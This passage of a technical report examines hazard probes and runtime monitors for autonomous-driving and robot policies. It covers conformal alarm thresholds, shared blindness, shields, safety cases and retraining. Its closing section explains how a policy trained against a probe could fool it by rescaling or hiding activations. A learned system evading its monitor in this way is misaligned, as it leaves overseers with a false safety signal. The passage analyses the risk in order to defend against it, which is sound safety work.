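Kenny and colleagues then recreated the three situations online for 120 people. Half received the explanation from CW-Net, and the other half received a generic one of similar length. Everyone rated how much they agreed with the driver's first, mistaken belief. The average rating was 3.37 with the CW-Net explanation and 5.46 with the generic one, a large and statistically significant difference.

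This shows that people accept the explanation, but the participants weren't asked to predict anything. Someone who reads that the car detected a stopped vehicle will probably stop blaming the cone, whether or not the statement is true. A third group given a plausible but false explanation would have shown how much of the effect depends on the explanation being true.

MIT News reports further results from the published version. In online studies built from real driving in Las Vegas, explanations significantly improved participants' predictions of what the car would do, and the safety driver's predictions improved too. The article gives no figures. A Czech news report, Centrum.cz's *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu*, adds that explanations helped most when the car's behaviour went against people's first intuition. If that is right, it is encouraging, because drivers most need help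 in those situations.

There is less evidence on explanations by expected reward. Towers, Ruggeri and Patel and their colleagues illustrate their methods with worked examples but don't test whether these help people understand a policy. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* asked participants to work out what simulated highway agents preferred. It compared two kinds of explanation, expected rewards split by component and a display of what would follow a different action, and combining them significantly improved participants' performance. People may therefore need to see what the alternative action would lead to alongside the expected reward for each component.

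An explanation can improve predictions without being true of the policy. Suppose passengers are told that the car brakes for trucks because it forecasts a collision, when it actually responds to the shape of a truck's rear doors. They will expect it to brake for every truck, and if it brakes for 90% of them, they will usually be right. But they will be wrong when it fails to brake, perhaps for a flatbed with no rear doors, which is when they should take over.

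Conversely, a list of 40 expected rewards can be entirely accurate for an Atari agent and still not help most people understand the agent.

Researchers can test whether an explanation is true of the policy by editing the policy's activations. To test whether it helps, they can give it to people, ask them to predict the policy's next action in new situations, and compare their predictions with those of people who received a false explanation or none. The situations should include many in which the policy makes mistakes, because on routine drives a true explanation and a merely plausible one lead to the same predictions.

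## Using hazard forecasts in a safety argument

Developers can use a hazard probe in a runtime monitor that brakes the car whenever the probe's score is high. The monitor can work even if the policy itself doesn't use the forecast.

Developers might also use a probe before deployment, as evidence of what the policy has learned. Test drives can't cover every street, so it would be reassuring to know that a policy brakes for trucks because it forecasts collisions, and not because of some cue that accompanied trucks in training. A high ROC-AUC can't support this claim about the policy's reasoning, which needs at least the baselines and activation edits described earlier. Even if the claim is true, the car may not brake hard enough. Alpamayo 1.5 often mentioned the pedestrian in its reasoning text and then planned a path that hit them.

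### Setting an alarm threshold

A runtime monitor needs a threshold that turns its score into a decision. Robotics researchers often set one by conformal prediction, which limits false alarms without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. The simplest version has five steps:

1. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α per episode, for example 5%.
2. Run the policy on $n$ episodes that end safely and that played no part in fitting the probe.
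3. Record the highest score in each episode.
4. Sort these maxima and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.
5. During deployment, raise an alarm as soon as the score exceeds the threshold.

With 99 safe drives and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest maximum. If the next safe drive takes place under the same conditions, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm on that drive is 5%. This calculation requires the drives to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order wouldn't change the probability of the results.

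The "+1" in the formula matters when there are few episodes. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, leaves it out and so treats its error rate as approximate. With 20 safe episodes, the uncorrected threshold would be the 19th smallest maximum, and a new safe episode would exceed it with a probability of 2 in 21, or 9.5%. The corrected threshold is the largest of the 20, which lowers the probability to 1 in 21, or 4.8%. With fewer than 19 episodes, no recorded score is high enough to guarantee a probability of 5% or less.

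The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets. An unlucky set of 99 drives can give a threshold with a true false-alarm rate of 8% or 9%. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a stricter guarantee, that the rate stays below α with a chosen probability over the calibration data. To be 95% sure of a rate below 5% with 99 drives, the threshold would have to be the second-highest maximum instead of the fifth-highest.

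A constant threshold suits a score that stays roughly level during a safe episode. The first version of *SAFE* adds up its outputs, so its score can only rise, and a constant threshold would be too strict late in a task or too lax early on. Functional conformal prediction lets the threshold follow the usual course of the score. As *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes it, one splits the safe episodes into two groups and computes the mean score $\mu_t$ at each step from the first. For each episode $j$ in the second group, one finds how far the score ever rose above that mean. In its plain form this is

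$$D_j = \max_t \left(s_t^{(j)} - \mu_t\right), \qquad \text{threshold}_t = \mu_t + h,$$

where $h$ is the $k$-th smallest $D_j$. The guarantee still covers the whole episode. An adaptive variant also lets the margin $h$ change over time.

### What the guarantee leaves out

*SAFE* describes its alarms as declaring a failure "with nominal confidence 1−α", where α is the share of successful attempts that set off an alarm. The share of alarms that are wrong can be far higher when failures are rare, so 1−α is not the probability that an alarm is correct.

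The guarantee also puts no limit on missed hazards. A monitor that always outputs zero satisfies it, because it never raises a false alarm. A safety argument needs a limit on missed hazards, which the same reasoning can provide given data from enough collisions. For each of 99 drives that ended in a collision, one would record the highest score that came early enough to act on, then use the fifth smallest of these scores as the threshold. At most 5% of new collisions of the same kind would then occur without a timely alarm. A 5% limit requires at least 19 collisions, and the resulting threshold may be so low that the alarm sounds constantly.

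Guaranteeing that false alarms are rare also requires many safe calibration drives. If each drive lasts five minutes, a false alarm rate of 5% per drive means about one drive with a false alarm every 100 minutes. To guarantee no more than one every 100 hours, α must be 1/1,200, which requires 1,199 safe calibration drives, or roughly 100 hours of driving.

### When conditions change

Exchangeability is a strong assumption for a machine that works outdoors. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changes in the environment, operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift as reasons the guarantee doesn't strictly hold in deployment. Successive measurements from one robot are also correlated. Treating a whole episode as one observation deals with correlation within the episode, but not with gradual changes between episodes, such as a camera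 lens getting dirtier.

New tasks alone can break the guarantee. *SAFE* set its thresholds using familiar tasks, and when the imitation-trained policies attempted new ones, the false alarm rate exceeded the chosen rate on three of five benchmarks.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tried to prepare the detector for such changes. The team added distracting objects to the scene, reworded the instructions, and ran the same kinds of imitation-trained policies under these conditions. They used the runs to train *SAFE*'s probe and set its threshold. The table gives the F1 score, averaged over nine values of α from 0.1 to 0.9.

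| Policy and setting | Always predicting failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The altered runs helped in all four settings. But on the real arm with π0, predicting failure every time scored higher than either detector. These scores are averages that include values of α no operator would choose, so a detector with a well-chosen threshold might do better. The calibration data for that policy contained only 14 successful runs under normal conditions and nine under altered ones. Rajaprakash and colleagues say their method improves calibration in practice but does not restore the formal guarantee, and may not help with changes unlike the ones they tried.

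A weaker guarantee holds if the change is known to be small. If ρ is the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, meaning the largest difference in any event's probability between them, the error rate is at most α + ρ. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves this bound for a different application. With α = 5% and ρ = 3%, false alarms could reach 8% of safe drives. Calibrating at 2% would bring the limit back to 5%, and *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a similar method that widens the margins to cover a bounded shift. If ρ is 5% or more, however, this bound can guarantee a 5% rate only for an alarm that never sounds. The bound also depends on ρ, which nobody can measure for a future winter.

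### The driving probe's numbers on the road

The driving probe of Liang and colleagues limits false positives to 5% of safe frames, without using conformal thresholds. The simulator runs at 20 frames a second, or 72,000 an hour. If nearly all of those frames are safe, about 3,600 would carry a false warning, which adds up to three minutes. False warnings tend to come in clusters, so the car would have 180 false alarms an hour if each cluster lasts one second, or 18 if each lasts ten. Liang and colleagues don't report the number of separate alarms, and ordinary driving may trigger fewer than the benchmark's routes.

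Even 18 false alarms an hour would be far too many for emergency braking, because a car that brakes hard for no reason endangers the traffic behind it. Limiting false alarms to one an hour, lasting one second, would require a false-positive rate of about 0.03% per frame. At that threshold, the probe would presumably detect a much smaller share of failures than the 49.7% it detected on DriveTransformer at a 5% false-positive rate.

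When the probe did give an alert on that policy, it came about 1.4 seconds before the event on average. A car at 50 km/h travels about 20 metres in that time. Braking hard on a dry road, at 7 m/s², it needs $v^2/2a$, or about 14 metres, to stop. That leaves about six metres, or 0.42 seconds at full speed, for all the delays between the alert and the start of braking.

| Speed | Distance covered in 1.41 s | Distance needed to stop | Time available for all delays |
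|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 11.8 m | 5.0 m | 0.81 s |
| 50 km/h | 19.6 m | 13.8 m | 0.42 s |
| 70 km/h | 27.4 m | 27.0 m | 0.02 s |
| 100 km/h | 39.2 m | 55.1 m | none |

The policy's own computing time takes up much of this margin. Reading the score from DriveTransformer's activations took 6.47 milliseconds on an A100 graphics processor, which Liang and colleagues give as 2.67% of the policy's runtime, so the policy must have needed about 0.24 seconds per step. The simulator can pause during each step, but a real car can't, so on that hardware the probe would output about four scores a second instead of 20. At 50 km/h, 0.24 seconds is more than half of the available delay. Requiring the alarm to persist for several frames, to suppress flickering, would use up more.

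These figures assume a stationary obstacle and an average warning. Some warnings will come later than average, and a few may be correct only by chance, since even a random alarm goes off before some events. Braking too late to stop still reduces the speed of impact. With a total delay of half a second, the car in the 50 km/h example would hit the obstacle at about 14 km/h.

### Shared blindness

Safety engineers combine safeguards because two independent ones rarely fail together. Suppose a policy misses one stopped truck in 1,000 and a monitor misses one in 100. If the misses are independent, both miss one truck in 100,000. But suppose the monitor reads the policy's activations, and half of the policy's misses happen because low sun washes out the truck in the camera image. The monitor then misses those trucks too, because its input has no information about them. Both now miss at least one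 truck in 2,000, at least 50 times as many as if the misses were independent.

If the activations are the same for the washed-out truck and for an empty road, every probe gives both scenes the same score, so a better probe can't fix the problem. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, analyze this limit in controllers that read selected features of a language model and decide whether it should assist, refuse or ask for clarification. They divide a controller's excess loss into three parts, due to missing information, restrictions on its decision rule, and imperfect fitting. Better rules and more training can reduce only the last two. With two on/off features as input, even the best possible controller did worse than one that had the full information. A driving probe reads many more numbers, but it also can't recover information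 that the policy's layers have discarded.

The probe is more useful when the activations contain information about the hazard but the later layers don't use it, as seems to have happened in ReCogDrive. How much a probe adds to a policy's safety therefore depends on why the policy fails, and can't be determined from the probe's overall detection rate alone. One would have to sort the policy's failures by cause, for example by covering a camera in some tests and leaving it clear in others, and measure how many the probe detects in each group.

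### Other sensors, simulation and shields

A monitor with its own sensors avoids the problem of washed-out images. A radar can measure the distance to a truck that doesn't show up in the camera image, and a simple rule can trigger the brakes when the time to collision gets too short. Such a monitor needs no access to the policy. It can have its own weaknesses, such as false returns from metal objects beside the road, but these are less likely to coincide with the policy's. In the tests by Kenny and colleagues, rule-based systems separate from the planner similarly stopped the car for the cyclist.

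The check on an action and the fallback that should follow can fail together even if their decision logic is separate. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that shared sensing, model or timing failures can defeat both. For example, if a probe, a rule and an emergency manoeuvre all run on the same computer and it stalls, all three will be late.

A car can also simulate the next few seconds before it acts. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts where a command would lead and rejects it if the result falls outside a set of acceptable states. An ordinary hazard probe doesn't provide a forecast for a particular action like this. One of the simpler versions in the study took 0.075 milliseconds per step. The forecast depends on the accuracy of the model behind it, though. If the model wrongly predicts that the truck ahead will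 keep moving, the monitor can approve a command that drives the car into it.

A shield turns such predictions into a rule about which actions are allowed. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute shields for reward-trained agents from a model of the environment. They define the risk of a state as the lowest achievable probability of a safety violation within $h$ steps, and the risk of an action as the average over the states it may lead to:

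$$\text{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\;\text{risk}(s',h-1)$$

The shield blocks every action with a risk above a chosen limit. If all actions exceed the limit, it allows only the least risky one. Another design might instead trigger a fixed fallback such as braking.

This risk differs from the hazard that a probe forecasts. The probe's labels give the hazard if the policy keeps driving, whereas the shield's formula gives the risk if the driving after the current action is as safe as possible. The shield therefore doesn't need to predict what the policy will do. For a policy that never brakes, approaching a distant truck has a high hazard but a low shield risk, because there is still time to stop. The shield begins to block "hold speed" just before stopping becomes impossible.

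In one test by Rieder and colleagues, a shield kept a simulated car at least 20 metres from other vehicles on a highway. With a risk limit of zero, an agent that starts in a safe state cannot break this rule in the model. But the table of allowed actions had 358 entries for two lanes at a fixed speed and 232,216 for three lanes at variable speed. City traffic, with pedestrians and hidden junctions, would need a far larger table or a coarser model. The guarantee also holds only if the model is right and the car's sensors report the correct state, so a shield that takes its distances from the same washed-out image will let the car drive on.

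| Safeguard | What it needs | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | Access to the policy, plus examples of failures | Anything the policy's layers don't represent |
| Monitor with its own sensors | Extra hardware and a braking rule | Objects its sensors or rule don't cover |
| Simulation of the next command | A fast model of the car and traffic | Behaviour missing from the model |
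| Shield | A model with known probabilities | A wrong model, or a wrong reading of the current state |

### Exact labels from a model checker

Model checking can also provide evidence before deployment. A model checker is a program that uses a mathematical model of a system to calculate whether a stated property holds, or with what probability. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) combines model checking with a study of activations. Its main example is a reward-trained policy for a simulated taxi that has to finish its jobs without running out of fuel.

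Gross and Spieker first queried the policy in every state it can reach, which gave them a model with one fixed action in each state. A model checker then verified a property such as "the taxi finishes two jobs with probability 1" and supplied the states relevant to it. They ran the network on those states and drew a graph in which each node is a neuron and each link is the correlation between two neurons' activations. They ranked the neurons with PageRank, the algorithm once used to rank web pages, which gives a high score to a neuron that correlates strongly with other high-scoring neurons.

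The highest-ranked inputs for finishing two jobs were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs completed. When Gross and Spieker cut the connections from these inputs, the probability of finishing two jobs fell from 1 to 0.25, as if the taxi were picking one of its four possible destinations at random. Cutting the top inputs for a single job reduced the probability of finishing it to zero. This confirms that the inputs matter, but no policy could do much better without knowing the passenger's destination. The study doesn't report the effect of cutting the same number of low-ranked inputs.

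The graphs are weaker evidence. The graph for a single job comes from only 12 states, so two unrelated neurons can easily show a correlation of 0.5. All the states behind a graph also share the same label, so the graph shows which neurons vary together while the taxi succeeds, not whether the network represents success. A safety case would rest on the model checker's result, and the graph would at most suggest where to look inside the network.

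In a small enough world, a model checker can calculate the exact chance of a bad event from every state the policy can reach, and these values could be used as labels to train a probe. The labels would have no sampling noise and would not depend on observing enough rare events, although they would still be near zero for a policy that avoids every hazard. A camera-driven car has too many states for this method.

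### What a safety case asks for

Developers of automated vehicles usually assemble such evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation, as when a policy fails to detect a truck in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers both kinds of hazard for AI components in road vehicles.

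A probe is best suited to the work on ISO 21448, which includes searching for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour. Engineers could rank thousands of simulated drives by the probe's hazard score and examine those where the score was high but the car didn't brake. A wrong score would then only waste some effort, and the engineers wouldn't have to claim that the policy uses the forecast.

Using the probe as a runtime monitor requires much more. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what each monitored condition should specify. The published driving probe meets only part of the list:

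| Item to specify | DriveTransformer probe |
|---|---|
| Assumption being monitored | No collision, traffic violation or route departure within two seconds |
| Signal and update rate | One risk score per policy step |
| Threshold | Fixed on validation routes |
| Response and its deadline | Not defined; at 50 km/h, full braking must begin a second before impact |
| Who confirms or resolves the event | Not defined |

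A warning of 1.4 seconds is far too short to hand control to a driver, so the only realistic response is automatic braking. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, normally gives a driver at least ten seconds to answer a request to take over before the car begins to stop by itself. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also recommends specifying what happens when the monitor itself fails, for example because its data is out of date. Liang and colleagues accept that safety certification would require separate validation, and that real-world deployment would require testing both the alerts and the response to them.

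### After retraining

A probe's weights apply to particular activations in a particular network, and retraining can change what those activations mean even if the car drives exactly as before. In the truck example, weights of 3 for the closing gap and 4 for the speed gave activations of (2, 1) a score of 10. Suppose the retrained layer outputs one-tenth of the old gap activation, and the next layer multiplies it by ten. The car acts the same, but the same scene now gives activations of (0.2, 1), and the old probe's score drops to 4.6. With a threshold of 8, the alarm would no longer go off, and there would be no visible sign that it had failed.

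If retraining changes the driving as well, the old rollouts no longer show which situations the policy gets into or how often it fails in them. The probe then needs new rollouts, a new fit, a new threshold and a new test on episodes used for neither the fit nor the threshold. A conformal guarantee no longer holds either, for the same reason. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that even updating the safety margins can invalidate the guarantee, because the new margins change the controllers' behavior and therefore the scores.

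Monitoring can create the need for retraining. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) studies a monitor that stops a robot when a learned safety function no longer behaves as it should. The stop protects the robot's surroundings but ends the task, so the developers use the recorded episodes to update the policy, the safety function or both. Because the monitor depends on the two together, developers must check it again after each update. A shield or a radar-based brake has an advantage here because neither relies on the policy's activations. Engineers would still have to test how the new policy and the old safeguard work together, but not whether the safeguard's input still means the same thing.

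### Training against the probe

Once a hazard probe works, it's tempting to make the policy minimise its score. The training loss might become

$$L = L_{\text{driving}} + \lambda\, \hat p_{\text{hazard}},$$

where $\hat p_{\text{hazard}}$ is the probe's output and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy can reduce this loss by keeping a longer distance from trucks, which is the intention. It can also do so by rescaling the gap activation as in the example above, which lowers the score from 10 to 4.6 and leaves the driving unchanged. Nothing in the formula favours the safer driving over the rescaling, and the rescaling may be easier to learn because it costs no progress along the route.

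Updating the probe during training fixes that problem, but the policy may then move the information into a form that a linear probe can't read. Blocking the gradient through the activations, so that the score acts only as an ordinary reward, removes the most direct way for this to happen, but the incentive remains because any change that lowers the score still earns more reward. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest average hazard score applies the same pressure more weakly.

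Training a policy on its hazard score does the most damage to a safety argument, because the score is then no longer independent evidence. Developers can test for this by measuring collisions and near misses directly. If the hazard score has fallen much more than the collision rate, the probe has probably stopped measuring danger. Fitting a new probe to the policy's new activations helps find the cause. If the new probe predicts failures as well as the original once did, the information is still in the activations and has only moved. If it does worse, the policy may have discarded the information or stored it in a form the new probe can't detect, or the remaining failures may be harder to predict.

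It is safer to train the policy on collisions and near misses measured in the simulator, and to keep the probe out of both training and checkpoint selection. The developers would then fit the probe after training, on rollouts of the policy they intend to deploy.
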